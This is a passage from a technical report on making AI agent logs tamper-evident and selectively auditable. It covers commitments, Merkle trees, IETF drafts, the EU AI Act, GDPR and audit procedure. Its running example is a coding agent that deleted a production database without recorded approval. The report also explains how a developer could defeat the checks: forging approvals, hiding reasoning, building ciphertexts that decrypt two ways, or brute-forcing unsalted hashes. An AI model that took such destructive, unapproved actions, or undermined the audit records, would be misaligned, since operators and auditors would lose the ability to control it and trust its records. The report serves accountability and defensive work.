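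Other logs have failed for equally ordinary reasons. The Spanish operator Izenpe used its real signing key for testing and accidentally produced two versions of its log. Another operator, IPng, retired a log in September 2025 after a software bug put incorrect data into its tree. A DigiCert log was retired in 2020 after its signing key may have been stolen. In *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, O'Brien (2020) wrote that Chrome could not distinguish accidental from intentional misbehaviour.

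The same ambiguity would affect a developer whose agent log failed a check after an accident, because restoring an old backup can leave the same cryptographic evidence as rewriting history. Under Certificate Transparency, a log that fails is retired whatever the cause. This does little harm, because each certificate needs receipts from several logs and one failure does not invalidate it. By July 2021, eight logs had failed without affecting web users. A developer could get similar protection by placing every root with at least two independent anchors.

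A log can also lose its contents. In April 2026 a log run by the certificate authority Sectigo could not return some of its entries because of a corrupted database index. A monitor's operator reported the fault, and Sectigo rebuilt the index and later moved the log to another machine (Stradling, 2026, *Elephant2026h1 index corruption and repair*). If Sectigo had lost the entries for good, copies would have survived elsewhere. Ayer's company alone keeps a 51-terabyte database of every log's contents, whereas a private trace usually has no such copies.

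### Signed digests in cloud computing

Amazon's CloudTrail provides tamper evidence for a private log. It records the commands that a customer's account sends to Amazon's cloud services. If the customer switches on integrity checking, CloudTrail also delivers a digest file every hour, containing a SHA-256 hash of each log file from that hour and the hash of the previous digest file. Amazon signs each digest file, and the customer can check the signature with Amazon's public key. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare their chain of batch roots to these files.

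CloudTrail delivers a digest file even for an hour with no activity, so a missing file is suspicious. In a system that publishes roots only when there is something to record, a suppressed log can look the same as an inactive agent.

An operator investigating its own agent also benefits because Amazon makes the record. The agent's developer cannot alter it, and the operator can delete log files but cannot forge replacements. The record is still incomplete. By default, CloudTrail logs commands that delete a whole database but leaves out most operations on individual stored files. An auditor must also trust Amazon, which could sign a false record.

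### How unsalted hashes exposed New York's taxi drivers

CloudTrail's digests have no salt, but this matters little because they stay with the customer. In 2014, New York's taxi regulator released unsalted hashes to the public when it answered a records request with details of about 173 million taxi trips. It had replaced each driver's licence number and each cab's medallion number with an MD5 hash to protect the drivers.

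Vijay Pandurangan explained in *On Taxis and Rainbows* (2014) why this failed. Licence numbers had six digits, or seven starting with 5, and medallion numbers followed one of three short patterns of letters and digits. These formats allowed only about 24 million possibilities. Pandurangan hashed all of them in under two minutes and restored the original numbers throughout the dataset within an hour.

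One clue was a hash that appeared on an implausible number of trips. It was the hash of "0", apparently a placeholder for missing data.

The attack would have worked against SHA-256 too, because it did not rely on MD5's known weaknesses. A secret random salt for each record would have stopped it, but would also have prevented researchers from linking trips by the same driver, and those links made the data useful. The regulator could have kept them by giving each driver a random number unrelated to the licence.

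### Message franking: opening one message to a third party

Facebook Messenger uses properly salted commitments for a task very close to selective opening. In end-to-end encrypted chats, the company cannot read messages, but it wants users to be able to report abuse. A screenshot is easy to fake, so Facebook needs evidence that the reported message is the one that the sender actually sent. Facebook's *Messenger Secret Conversations* (2016) calls its solution franking:

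1. The sender's app draws a random 256-bit value N, adds it to the message to form M, and computes a tag T = HMAC(N, M).
2. It encrypts M and sends the result to Facebook with T.
3. Facebook computes a stamp R = HMAC(K, T || context), where K is a secret key that only Facebook holds and the context includes the sender, the recipient and the time. It passes everything to the recipient.
4. The recipient's app decrypts M, finds N inside and recomputes T. If the tag is wrong, the app discards the message without displaying it.
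5. To report abuse, the recipient sends Facebook M, N, R and the context. Facebook recomputes T and checks its own stamp.

In the terms used for agent traces, T is a commitment, N is its salt, and R serves as an anchor. The recipient can open one message without revealing the rest of the conversation. Meta kept the option to report messages when it made end-to-end encryption the default in Messenger, as *Launching Default End-to-End Encryption on Messenger* (2023) explains.

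Franking works well partly because the sender makes the commitment and the recipient opens it, so a sender who regrets a message cannot stop the recipient from reporting it. With an agent trace, the developer normally makes the commitments and decides which ones to open. The developer could give up some of this control by sending the user the openings for node 1 (the request) and node 8 (the final report) when the task ends. The user's software would check them immediately, as Messenger does, and the user could later prove, without the developer's help, what the agent had reported.

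Facebook deliberately designed its stamp, R, so that only someone with the key K can check it. A recipient who leaks a message therefore cannot prove to the public that it is genuine. This is a benefit for private conversations but would be a defect in an agent log, because a court would have to take the key holder's word that the log is genuine. An ordinary digital signature in place of R would let anyone check the log.

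### One ciphertext that opened to two images

Facebook considered this method too slow for photos and videos, so the sender's app instead encrypted the file with AES-GCM, a fast and widely used cipher, and uploaded the ciphertext. It then franked a short message containing the file's identifier, the encryption key and a SHA-256 digest of the ciphertext. When someone reported the file, Facebook checked the short message, compared the digest with the ciphertext and decrypted the file.

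*Fast Message Franking* (Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues, 2018) showed how to defeat this scheme with a single ciphertext that decrypted to an abusive image under one key and a harmless image under another. The attacker sent two messages with the same file identifier but different keys, and the recipient saw both images. When the recipient reported them, every cryptographic check passed, but Facebook's software kept only one image for each identifier, so the report contained only the harmless one.

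The trick is possible because AES-GCM does not commit to its key. It encrypts by combining the text with a stream of bits that depends on the key, so the same ciphertext produces different text under a different key. An authentication tag is supposed to reveal the wrong key. For ciphertext blocks C₁ to C_n, with no additional data, the tag is

tag = C₁H^(n+1) ⊕ C₂Hⁿ ⊕ ... ⊕ C_nH² ⊕ LH ⊕ P,

where L encodes the length, and H and P depend on the key. The multiplications take place in a finite field with 2¹²⁸ elements. An attacker who knows both keys can write down this expression for each of them, set the two equal, and leave one 16-byte block unknown. The result is a linear equation, which a computer solves instantly. The solved block decrypts to meaningless bytes, but image files can contain sections that a viewer ignores.

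Facebook fixed its software to handle duplicates more carefully and paid the researchers a bounty. The cipher still has the weakness, and Grubbs's *Hunting Invisible Salamanders* lists ChaCha20-Poly1305, another popular cipher, as having the same problem.

Anchoring an agent's encrypted reasoning does not necessarily commit the developer to one text. A dishonest developer could prepare a ciphertext for node 4 that decrypts to different texts under two keys, anchor it, and later choose which key to give the court. It would have to prepare the ciphertext before the accident. If the developer encrypted node 4 honestly, finding a second key that passes the tag check would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, and the decrypted text would almost certainly be gibberish.

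The simplest protection is to anchor a salted hash of the plaintext alongside the ciphertext. Dodis and colleagues designed a method that encrypts and commits in a single pass of SHA-256, so speed is no longer a strong reason to omit the commitment.

### Encrypted and signed reasoning from model providers

Operators that rent a model often receive its reasoning only in a form they cannot read. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* states that, for safety, users of models such as o3 see the reasoning only as a summary. Customers can also request an encrypted version. According to OpenAI's reference documentation, a customer whose conversations OpenAI does not store can send the encrypted reasoning back with the next request so that the model can continue from it.

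Customers whose conversations OpenAI stores may be unable to get the encrypted reasoning. In *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a user reports that OpenAI's system rejected a request for the encrypted reasoning from a stored response. OpenAI would then hold the only copy of the full reasoning.

Anthropic's 2025 documentation described signed blocks of Claude's thinking. When a customer sent a block back, Anthropic used the signature to confirm that Claude had written it. For newer models, the visible text was a summary, and the signature field also carried the full reasoning, encrypted. Google's Gemini models returned similar "thought signatures". These differ from ordinary digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key. Anthropic told customers to treat the field as opaque and offered no public key for it.

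Suppose the operator in the deleted-database example kept the encrypted reasoning for node 4 and now wants to use it against the model's provider. It faces several obstacles:

- It may be unable to prove where the encrypted text came from. The fields that ExOpenAI, a third-party programming library, lists for an OpenAI reasoning item include an identifier, a summary and the encrypted content, but no signature or hash.
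- Only the provider can decrypt it. If the provider hands over a readable version, the operator cannot confirm that it matches without the key.
- Even with the key, a match is conclusive only if the encryption commits to that key. OpenAI's description of the field does not name the cipher.
- The description also does not say how long OpenAI keeps the keys. Once a key is gone, nobody can read the reasoning.

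Xing and colleagues similarly conclude that existing chatbot platforms offer no reliable way to verify what a model generated, in what context and when.

A provider could remove most of these obstacles without revealing any reasoning. With each response, it could return a salted commitment to the full reasoning and an ordinary signature on that commitment, together with the request's identifier and the time. The commitment and signature would take 96 bytes with SHA-256 and Ed25519. The provider would keep the text and the salt, but could not later give a court a different text.

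Until providers do this, an operator can put the encrypted reasoning into node 4 and anchor the trace as usual. The provider then cannot plausibly claim that the operator invented the encrypted text after the dispute began, but the operator still needs the provider to decrypt it.

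## Draft standards and legal rules

If model providers returned signed commitments to their reasoning, operators and auditors would need a common format to check them. Several people have proposed formats for agent records to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The proposals differ widely in what an auditor could verify. European law requires some AI systems to keep logs but does not require them to be tamper-evident.

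### Status of the proposals

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for recording an agent's whole conversation. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes one for recording single actions with outside consequences, such as payments. Farley's receipts, mentioned earlier, record decisions about whether an agent may use a tool.

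All three are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire after six months unless renewed. They are individual proposals and have no standing as standards. Birkholz and colleagues said in slides for an IETF meeting that they wrote theirs because the IETF had no standard for such records. Their second version is dated 31 August 2026, and Farley's fourth, numbered 03, is from the same month. Emirdag's only version expired on 15 October 2026.

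Some authors also have a commercial interest. Farley works at ScopeBlind, which makes software that issues the receipts, and Emirdag works at VERIDIC, which publishes the record format that the proposal uses. Gomes Marques wrote *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* for another company, Asqav.

One relevant document is finished. In June 2026 the IETF published *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). It describes a system called SCITT, in which an issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against its admission rules, adds it to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt. Anyone can then check the issuer's signature and the receipt. For an agent trace, the receipt works as an anchor.

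### One signature over a whole conversation

Birkholz and colleagues' format has five types of entry: messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events. Most of the deleted-database trace fits these types. The plan and node 4 become reasoning entries, while the delete command and the hosting provider's reply become a tool call and a tool result with a shared identifier. The format has no entry type for human approval, so the harness would have to record node 5 as a system event with custom fields. Entries also nest in a tree, which has no standard way to show that node 6 depends on nodes 3, 4 and 5.

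The format requires few fields. Timestamps are optional on every entry, and a record's list of entries can be empty. The first version described numeric timestamps as seconds in one place and milliseconds in another. A program that read seconds as milliseconds would date the PocketOS deletion to January 1970. The August version from Birkholz and colleagues uses milliseconds in both places.

A reasoning entry can hold readable text, encrypted text or both. The field for encrypted text is a plain string, with no standard place to name the cipher or store a commitment to the original text. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that auditing encrypted reasoning depends on the provider's cooperation.

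The developer signs the record once. If P is the complete record as a string of bytes, the signature is, leaving out some fixed framing,

σ = Sign(key, header || P).

The auditor needs all of P to verify σ. If the developer sends node 6 without the other seven nodes, the bytes are different and the check fails. If the developer sends a hash of P with node 6, the auditor could check the signature under some signature schemes, but still could not tell whether node 6 was part of P.

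One way around this is to sign smaller pieces. *Verifiable Agent Conversations*, a presentation about the format, recommends a separate record for each tool call when selective disclosure is expected. The developer could then hand over the record containing node 6 and keep the others. However, the developer could also discard a record without anyone noticing, unless something else fixed the number and order of the records.

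A better solution is to put a Merkle root of salted commitments in P and sign that. The auditor could then check σ without seeing any node, and the developer could open node 6 with an inclusion proof. The format accepts extra fields, so a developer could do this today. Birkholz and colleagues suggest using commitments to keep a record verifiable after personal data is deleted, but they don't define a field for them.

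The format also has a summary header for readers who do not want to open the whole record. It contains the session identifier, the start time and an optional SHA-256 hash of P. The signature does not cover this header, so someone who intercepts the record could change the start time there and the signature would still verify. An auditor should therefore take these values from the signed record.

Birkholz and colleagues aim, among other goals, to provide assurance that the record matches the conversation that occurred, but they concede in their security section that edits made before signing are undetectable. They tell developers to sign only after the conversation ends or at set checkpoints. A developer who changed node 5 to "approved" before the next checkpoint would produce a valid record.

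### Unsalted hashes held by a custodian

Under Emirdag's proposal, an independent custodian keeps the log and runs a SCITT transparency service. The operator signs a record of each "material action" and submits it to the service. Material actions include changes to an outside system that are hard to undo, so the database deletion would count.

Each record contains SHA-256 hashes of the agent's input, its output, and the input and output of every tool call. The optional reasoning_hash field contains a hash of the reasoning. If the operator removes a sensitive value before signing, it adds a redaction receipt with the name of the field and a hash of the original value. None of these hashes has a salt, and the format has no field for one.

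As with any plain digest, short fields are the easiest to guess. Emirdag requires at least one redaction receipt for payments, credit decisions and access to regulated data, and says that these records therefore never contain raw personal data. But an attacker could still recover a redacted 16-digit card number. The first six digits identify the bank and the last is a check digit, so an attacker who knows the bank has a billion possibilities to try, and a graphics card can hash them all in seconds. The redaction receipt also includes the field's name, so the attacker knows what format to guess.

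The custodian can do this to every record it holds, as can anyone who receives a copy. People who see only the signed header would find this harder, because the header's hash covers the whole record, including an identifier with 74 random bits. That identifier acts as a salt until they also see the custodian's receipt, which contains it. Adding a 32-byte salt to each field's hash, and keeping the salt with the original value, would fix the problem without changing the rest of the design.

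### Does a chain hash equal an inclusion proof?

The custodian joins each agent's records in a chain:

chain_hash = SHA-256(content_hash || prev_chain_hash || timestamp || agent_id).

The two hashes take 32 bytes each and the timestamp takes 8. The agent identifier comes last, preceded by its length, so two different sets of fields cannot produce the same bytes.

The chain hash in a receipt fixes that record and every record before it. A Merkle inclusion proof connects a record to a root that also covers later records, which a single chain hash cannot do. Emirdag's claim that the chain hash gives "the same structural guarantee as a Merkle tree inclusion proof" is therefore only partly right. To check a record in the middle of a million against the latest chain hash, a regulator would need 20 MB of later content hashes and timestamps, compared with 640 bytes for a Merkle proof.

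Without those later records, a reader has only the custodian's assurance that the record belongs in the log. A dishonest custodian and operator could sign two versions of record 6, one with the approval and one without, and give two readers different receipts. Both would pass Emirdag's four-step check, which uses only the record, the previous chain hash and the operator's public key. The operator of a Merkle log can also show different versions to different readers, but two auditors with the same root can each check their own record with little computation and know that both records belong to the same log. Emirdag acknowledges that collusion defeats the design, and plans to give the chain a formally registered proof format in a later version.

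The protection against missing records is also weaker than Emirdag suggests. Records have consecutive numbers, and a gap is supposed to reveal suppression even if someone has compromised the recording software. That works if a record disappears after receiving its number. If the software discards the record of the delete command before numbering it, the next action gets that number and no gap appears.

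The timing rules have a similar gap. The operator must submit a record within five minutes of capturing it, but no rule limits the time between the action and its capture. The operator could spend a day rewriting the record of a deletion, then enter a capture time of one minute ago. The record would show a suspicious day-long delay, but the custodian would have to accept it. An operator willing to falsify the time of the action as well could hide the delay.

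### Farley's salted leaves

Only Farley's optional "commitment mode" provides selective opening with salts. Suppose a receipt commits to five fields: action, approval, environment, model and principal (the person or company the agent acts for). For the approval field in the deleted-database example, the issuer writes this leaf:

`{"name":"approval","salt":"...","value":"none"}`

The dots stand for a 32-byte salt written as 43 characters, which makes the whole leaf 87 bytes long. The issuer puts a zero byte in front, hashes the result with SHA-256 and does the same for the other fields. It sorts the leaves by name and builds a Merkle tree with the rules of Certificate Transparency:

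```
               root
              /    \
           T₀₃      L₄ principal
          /    \
       T₀₁      T₂₃
       / \      / \
      L₀  L₁   L₂  L₃
```

L₀ to L₃ are action, approval, environment and model. The root goes into the receipt as committed_fields_root, and the issuer signs the receipt. To open the approval field:

1. The issuer reveals the name, value and salt.
2. It also sends the leaf's position (1, counting from zero), the number of leaves (5) and the sibling hashes L₀, T₂₃ and L₄.
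3. The auditor rebuilds the leaf and hashes it.
4. The position and the number of leaves tell the auditor on which side each sibling goes. The auditor combines the hashes and compares the result with the signed root.
5. The auditor checks the signature with a public key obtained from somewhere other than the receipt, because a forger could include a key of their own.

Opening the principal field takes only one sibling, T₀₃. Farley warns that software assuming a tree padded to eight leaves will expect three siblings and reject this valid proof.

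The construction is sound for a single leaf, but an auditor can still draw a wrong conclusion from a valid opening because no step checks that field names are unique. A dishonest issuer could include two leaves named "approval", one with the value "none" and the other with "approved", and later open whichever suits it. Because the leaves are sorted by name, the auditor can catch this by asking for the names of the neighbouring leaves. Alternatively, the issuer could publish the full list of names in the signed part of the receipt. The remedy is easier for a trace because a leaf's position can serve as its node number.

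Second, the signature does not cover the number of leaves. The issuer could open the principal field and claim that the tree has two leaves instead of five, with T₀₃ as the other leaf. The auditor would calculate the same root and believe that only one field remained closed. Signing the number of leaves with the root would prevent this.

Farley lists six test vectors, which are worked examples that programmers can compare with their own software's output:

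| Test | What it checks |
|---|---|
| A receipt with no committed fields | Encoding and signature |
| Four committed fields | The root and a two-hash proof for each field |
| A chain of three receipts | The hash that links each receipt to the one before |
| An altered Merkle proof | The verifier must reject it |
| A chain with two signature schemes | Each receipt passes under its own scheme |
| A number of leaves that is not a power of two | The uneven tree shape shown above |

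These tests use fixed salts so that everyone gets the same results. They mainly check whether two honest programs agree. Only the altered proof represents an attack, and no test covers duplicate names or a false number of leaves. Agreement is still worth testing. According to Farley, a reader who built an independent verifier found that version 02 contradicted itself about which bytes to sign, and another reader had found a similar contradiction in version 01.

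### Permission, execution and approval

Correctly opening one of Farley's decision receipts does not show that the agent did anything. "Allow" means that the software permitted the delete command, which may then have failed or never run. Farley therefore calls for a second receipt after execution. To establish that the database was deleted, an auditor needs that receipt or the hosting provider's record.

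A receipt in Farley's format may include a claim signed by someone other than the developer, such as an engineer who authorized the action. This can be better evidence of human approval than a field the developer fills in. Farley tells auditors to give the claim weight only if they got the engineer's key independently and know that the developer does not control it. Even then, a developer could attach an engineer's approval of a login repair to the command that deleted the database, because the signed claim does not include the tool's name or the session. The auditor can detect the mismatch if the engineer's claim contains a hash of the exact command.

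The receipts can also form a chain, which, like other such chains, is vulnerable to truncation. Farley therefore forbids verifiers from calling a chain complete unless they can check it against a signed count and final hash. The count and hash also need an anchor, which Farley does not specify, though a proof of concept sends receipts to Rekor, a public transparency log.

| What an auditor gets | Birkholz and colleagues | Emirdag | Farley's commitment mode |
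|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of one item while others stay closed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protection of short closed items from guessing | None for readable text | None | Yes, with secret random salts |
| Reasoning text | Readable or encrypted | Optional unsalted hash | No dedicated field |
| Evidence that the latest records are present | No | Only from the custodian | Only from an outside count |
| Outside evidence of the date | If the developer adds a SCITT receipt | The custodian's receipt | If the developer anchors the receipt |

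### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes logging duties on providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems. Providers develop a system or put their name on it, while deployers use it in their work and roughly correspond to an agent's operator.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
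| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for a suitable period, normally at least six months |
| 21 | Provider | Give authorities access to the logs it controls after a reasoned request |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system and keep the logs it controls, normally for at least six months |

Under Article 12, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The article lists required contents in detail only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Logs for those systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

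These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent is in neither group, so the Act would probably not have required logs of the PocketOS deletion even if the high-risk rules had been in force.

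None of the four articles requires hashes, signatures or any other cryptographic evidence of tampering, although Emirdag describes Article 12 as concerning "tamper-resistant logging" and Birkholz and colleagues match their signature to Article 19. A provider could comply with an ordinary database that it can edit. Birkholz and colleagues also cite Article 19 for the authorities' right of access, which is in Article 21, so the drafts' compliance tables are not a reliable guide to the law.

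The Act does not require reasoning text either. Article 12 covers events, and a log of tool calls, results and approvals could meet its purposes. Article 86 gives some people affected by a high-risk system's decision the right to have the deployer explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the deployer does not have to hand over what the model wrote. A log limited to nodes 5, 6 and 7 could therefore be lawful even though it omits the agent's stated reason for acting.

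If a provider uses commitments, it must also keep the openings, meaning the salts and the original text. A log of closed commitments would not help an authority identify a risk, and destroying the openings after a month would defeat the six-month minimum. Being able to open commitments selectively does not give the provider a right to choose what the authority sees. Once Article 21 applies to a log, the authority can request any part of it that the provider controls, and the commitments help the authority check that the provider has not altered the log.

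The phrase "under their control" matters when an agent runs on a rented model, because an operator that receives only a summary of the model's reasoning cannot keep the full text. If the model comes from a separate company that did not supply the high-risk system, the logging articles may not require that company to keep the full text either.

### Standards on AI logging

ISO/IEC 24970, *AI system logging*, is the standard closest to the subject. It was still a draft when Birkholz and colleagues cited it in February 2026. Finished documents cover logging more briefly. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, includes event logs among its controls for organizations that manage AI systems. TS 104 223, published by the European standards body ETSI in April 2025, requires operators to log system and user actions for security and incident investigations.

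In the same document, ETSI also tells operators to monitor the "internal states" of their AI systems. Birkholz and colleagues match this to reasoning entries, which is debatable because a model's reasoning text is output. Payment card industry guidance comes closer to covering reasoning. As Birkholz and colleagues quote it, logs should "where possible" be sufficient to audit the prompts and the reasoning process behind an output. The words "where possible" allow for systems whose reasoning the operator never receives.

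General security standards have gone further in addressing tampering. NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, has a control for using cryptography to protect the integrity of audit records, and the baseline for high-impact federal systems includes it. A US agency running an agent on such a system could therefore have a stronger duty to protect the log cryptographically than a company running a high-risk system under the AI Act.

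### Personal data in permanent logs

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many cases. Erasure is difficult when a commitment to that data is anchored in a public log that nobody can rewrite. If node 1 contains a user's words, the developer can delete the text but not the commitment.

In its 2018 guidance on blockchains, the French data-protection authority, CNIL, advises against putting readable personal data on a chain and prefers a cryptographic commitment. If that is not possible, CNIL accepts a hash made with a secret key, or encryption. It allows an unkeyed hash, or readable text, only as a last resort, when the purpose justifies it and an impact assessment finds the remaining risk acceptable. Emirdag's redaction hashes would be in this last category, although their purpose is to protect personal data.

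CNIL also considered destroying the values needed to check a commitment. Nobody can then prove or verify what the commitment contains, which brings the result close to erasure. But CNIL did not rule that this generally satisfies the right to erasure, and left the question open to further assessment.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, published draft guidelines on blockchains for consultation in April 2025. They are stricter in tone, generally treating encrypted or hashed personal data as still personal and rejecting technical impossibility as an excuse for ignoring people's rights. The board warns that compliance might require deleting the whole blockchain if its designers made no provision for erasure. It views perfectly hiding commitments more favourably, because a commitment reveals nothing about the original data once that data and the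 random value used to create the commitment are deleted.

This gives Pedersen commitments a legal advantage for personal data, but a developer loses that advantage by adding a hash to keep them binding against quantum computers. A regulator that considers what anyone could realistically recover should see little difference between a perfectly hiding commitment and a salted hash whose salt is gone, but one that insists on perfect hiding might not accept the hash.

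In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's highest court held that data with the names replaced by codes is not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it. It depends partly on whether the holder has means reasonably likely to identify the person. By that reasoning, the operator of a transparency log that stores only a salted commitment may hold no personal data, even though the developer who keeps the opening does.

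A developer who destroys the opening therefore has a strong argument that the data has been erased, but only if every copy is destroyed. An auditor who received node 1 with its salt can still prove what the user wrote. The GDPR generally requires the developer to tell such recipients about the erasure, but the developer cannot check that they have deleted their copies. Other nodes, such as the final report in node 8, may also repeat the user's words, and the developer would have to erase those passages too.

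Metadata can identify someone even after the text is deleted. Emirdag's signed header contains the agent's identifier and the time of each action. If an agent works for only one person, the header records when that person used it. Emirdag recommends restricting access to this information but leaves erasure to the custodian, whose log must not allow deletion. A developer could reduce the problem by using a new random identifier for each run and keeping the link to the user in a private database that the developer can erase.

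The right to erasure has exceptions for data that a developer needs to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. After an accident like the database deletion, the developer could have good grounds to refuse a request to destroy the opening of node 1. The AI Act's six-month minimum is a weaker reason to refuse, because Articles 19 and 26 set that minimum unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise.

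## Selective opening in investigations and disputes

After an accident, the developer usually holds the openings and has the most to lose from what they contain. A procedure agreed beforehand can let an auditor decide what to read. In the main AI investigations of 2026, such a procedure could have shown whether anyone had altered or withheld committed records after the event, but it would not have answered most of the questions investigators found hardest.

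### An audit in seven steps

Suppose the developer and the operator in the deleted-database example have agreed on this procedure:

1. While the agent runs, the developer commits to each node and places the root and the number of nodes with an outsider.
2. The developer keeps every node's text and salt. When it learns of an accident, it suspends routine deletion.
3. The auditor gets the root and the number of nodes from the outsider, and only then chooses which nodes to open.
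4. The auditor sends the developer the list with a deadline, say ten working days.
5. For each node, the developer supplies the text, salt and inclusion proof, or a written reason for not doing so.
6. The auditor checks each opening against the root and compares the anchor's date with the date of the accident.
7. The auditor reports which nodes passed, failed, were refused or were lost, and how many others stayed closed.

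Binding prevents the developer from changing a node during a delay. But without a deadline, the auditor could not tell a slow answer from a refusal.

The outsider in step 1 holds only a root, so the text could still disappear. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the parties need a separate agreement on who stores the text and who may see it. For example, a law firm could hold an encrypted second copy, with the key split among the firm, the developer and an arbitrator so that any two can recover it. The firm and the arbitrator could then open a node even if the developer refused. Occasional test openings would show whether the copy contained the real text.

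Selective opening offers little protection against a court order. In their recorder, Bindschaedler and colleagues derive each event's key from a batch key, so a court that obtained the batch key could read every event in the batch. They therefore claim selective disclosure only for cooperative audits.

### Who chooses the nodes

A developer who chooses which nodes to open can mislead an auditor with genuine text. The developer could open node 2, in which the agent plans to wipe the staging database, and node 8, in which the agent reports a mistake, but keep node 4 closed if the reasoning there was incriminating. Nodes 2 and 8 would pass every check, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the agent made an honest mistake. A developer with thousands of runs could also show the auditor only a run in which the agent asked for permission.

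Random selection prevents this. Suppose a trace has n nodes, k of them contain evidence of misconduct, and the auditor opens s nodes at random. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, there are C(n, s) possible samples, and C(n − k, s) of them miss all k bad nodes. Therefore

Pr(at least one bad node) = 1 − C(n − k, s)/C(n, s).

For n = 1,000, k = 10 and s = 100, the chance of missing every bad node is

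(900/1000) × (899/999) × ... × (891/991) ≈ 0.35,

so the auditor has about a 65% chance of finding at least one. Raising this to 95% takes about 258 openings. If the developer chose, it could open 990 nodes and the chance would still be zero.

| Random openings out of 1,000 | 1 bad node | 10 bad nodes | 50 bad nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 65% | Over 99% |
| 500 | 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

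Random sampling works well for common faults, such as an agent that often skips approval, but badly when the case depends on a single node. Opening half the trace to find that node would give up much of the privacy that commitments offer. After an accident, the auditor should start at the harmful action and follow its links backwards, then open a random sample to look for problems elsewhere.

The random choice must depend on something the developer cannot predict when it anchors the root. If the parties computed the choice from the root alone, the developer could keep drawing new salts and rebuilding the tree until the sample missed all ten bad nodes. With 100 openings, this would take about three attempts on average. Computing the choice from both the root and a public random number released after anchoring would prevent this. It would also stop an auditor from targeting trade secrets while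 claiming to sample at random.

### Refused and lost openings

How suspicious a refusal is depends on how often honest developers would refuse too. In terms of odds,

odds after refusal = odds before × Pr(refusal if the node is damaging) / Pr(refusal if it is harmless).

For node 3, the ratio is close to 1, because almost any developer would refuse to reveal a working access token. If the developer committed to the token separately, it has much less reason to keep the rest of the node closed. Node 5 contains only the approval status, so refusing to open it is much more suspicious.

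A refusal to open node 4 is harder to judge because a developer may have commercial reasons to protect reasoning text. If 60% of developers would refuse to open a damaging node 4 and 20% would refuse to open a harmless one, a refusal triples the odds that the node is damaging, which would raise an auditor's estimate from 10% to 25%. These refusal rates are invented, and an auditor would rarely know the real ones. But the auditor can make a refusal more informative by offering to let a neutral expert read node 4 in private. A developer who rejects that offer can no longer explain the refusal as a way to keep the text from competitors.

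When the developer claims to have lost an opening, the auditor should check what else is missing. If a disk failure destroyed a week of openings, the loss is little evidence of what node 4 contained. If only node 4's opening is missing, accidental loss is harder to believe. If the developer derived all the salts from one run key, it could not have lost node 4's salt alone, though it could have lost the text. It might also have deleted the text before the accident, under a retention schedule or at a user's request. The developer can make such explanations credible by committing to a record of each deletion when it happens.

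Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. A commitment can help prove that a record existed, but the opponent still has to prove intent.

### Tracing faults and clearing honest parties

When several companies' agents cause harm together, an honest company needs a way to clear itself. PeerReview, a system that Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel published in 2007, provides one for computers in a network. Each computer logs its messages and signs commitments to the log. Other computers, acting as witnesses, compare these commitments and replay the log through a correct copy of the software.

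If a computer's log conflicts with the replay, or if the computer has signed two incompatible histories, the witnesses have proof of a fault. Anyone can check this proof, and the system classes the computer as exposed. A computer that does not answer a request is only suspected until it answers.

PeerReview guarantees that if a fault affects a correct computer, a faulty one will eventually be exposed or come under lasting suspicion. It also guarantees that correct computers are never exposed and can always clear themselves of suspicion. Both guarantees require the software to behave identically on replay, messages to arrive eventually, and each computer to have at least one honest witness.

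The distinction between suspicion and exposure suits agent audits. A developer that refuses to open node 4 would be suspected, while one that signed two versions of the trace would be exposed. An honest developer that has lost the opening cannot clear itself by producing it, which is another reason to keep a second copy.

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) extends this kind of accountability to harm caused by teams of agents. Each party signs its messages and cites the earlier ones it acted on, and a recorder seals the messages in Merkle trees. For each party, the system reports what duties the party had, whether it breached them, whether its actions contributed to the outcome, and how much harm resulted.

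A party's degree of responsibility comes from the formula

ρ = 1/(|X| + |W|),

where X is a smallest set of messages that would have had to be different to prevent the harm, and W is a set of other messages held fixed while testing this. If several such sets include the party's messages, the system uses the highest score. Suppose two agents each send a delete command and either command would have been enough. Preventing the deletion requires changing both, so X contains two messages, W is empty and each agent scores 1/2. An agent whose command arrives after the database has gone scores zero.

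Du and Chen prove that their system never finds a party culpable if that party's own recorded messages complied with its duties. This protects honest parties even from insiders with valid signing keys. In 600 simulated attacks, the insiders always made an innocent party a real cause of the harm, but the system never found that party culpable.

Deleting evidence also fails to clear a guilty party. When messages are missing, the system reports a range of possible responsibility instead of a single value. In 450 deletion tests, the range always included the true value, and the system always identified whose messages were missing. When the researchers forged entries in an unsigned copy of the same record, every forgery framed an innocent party.

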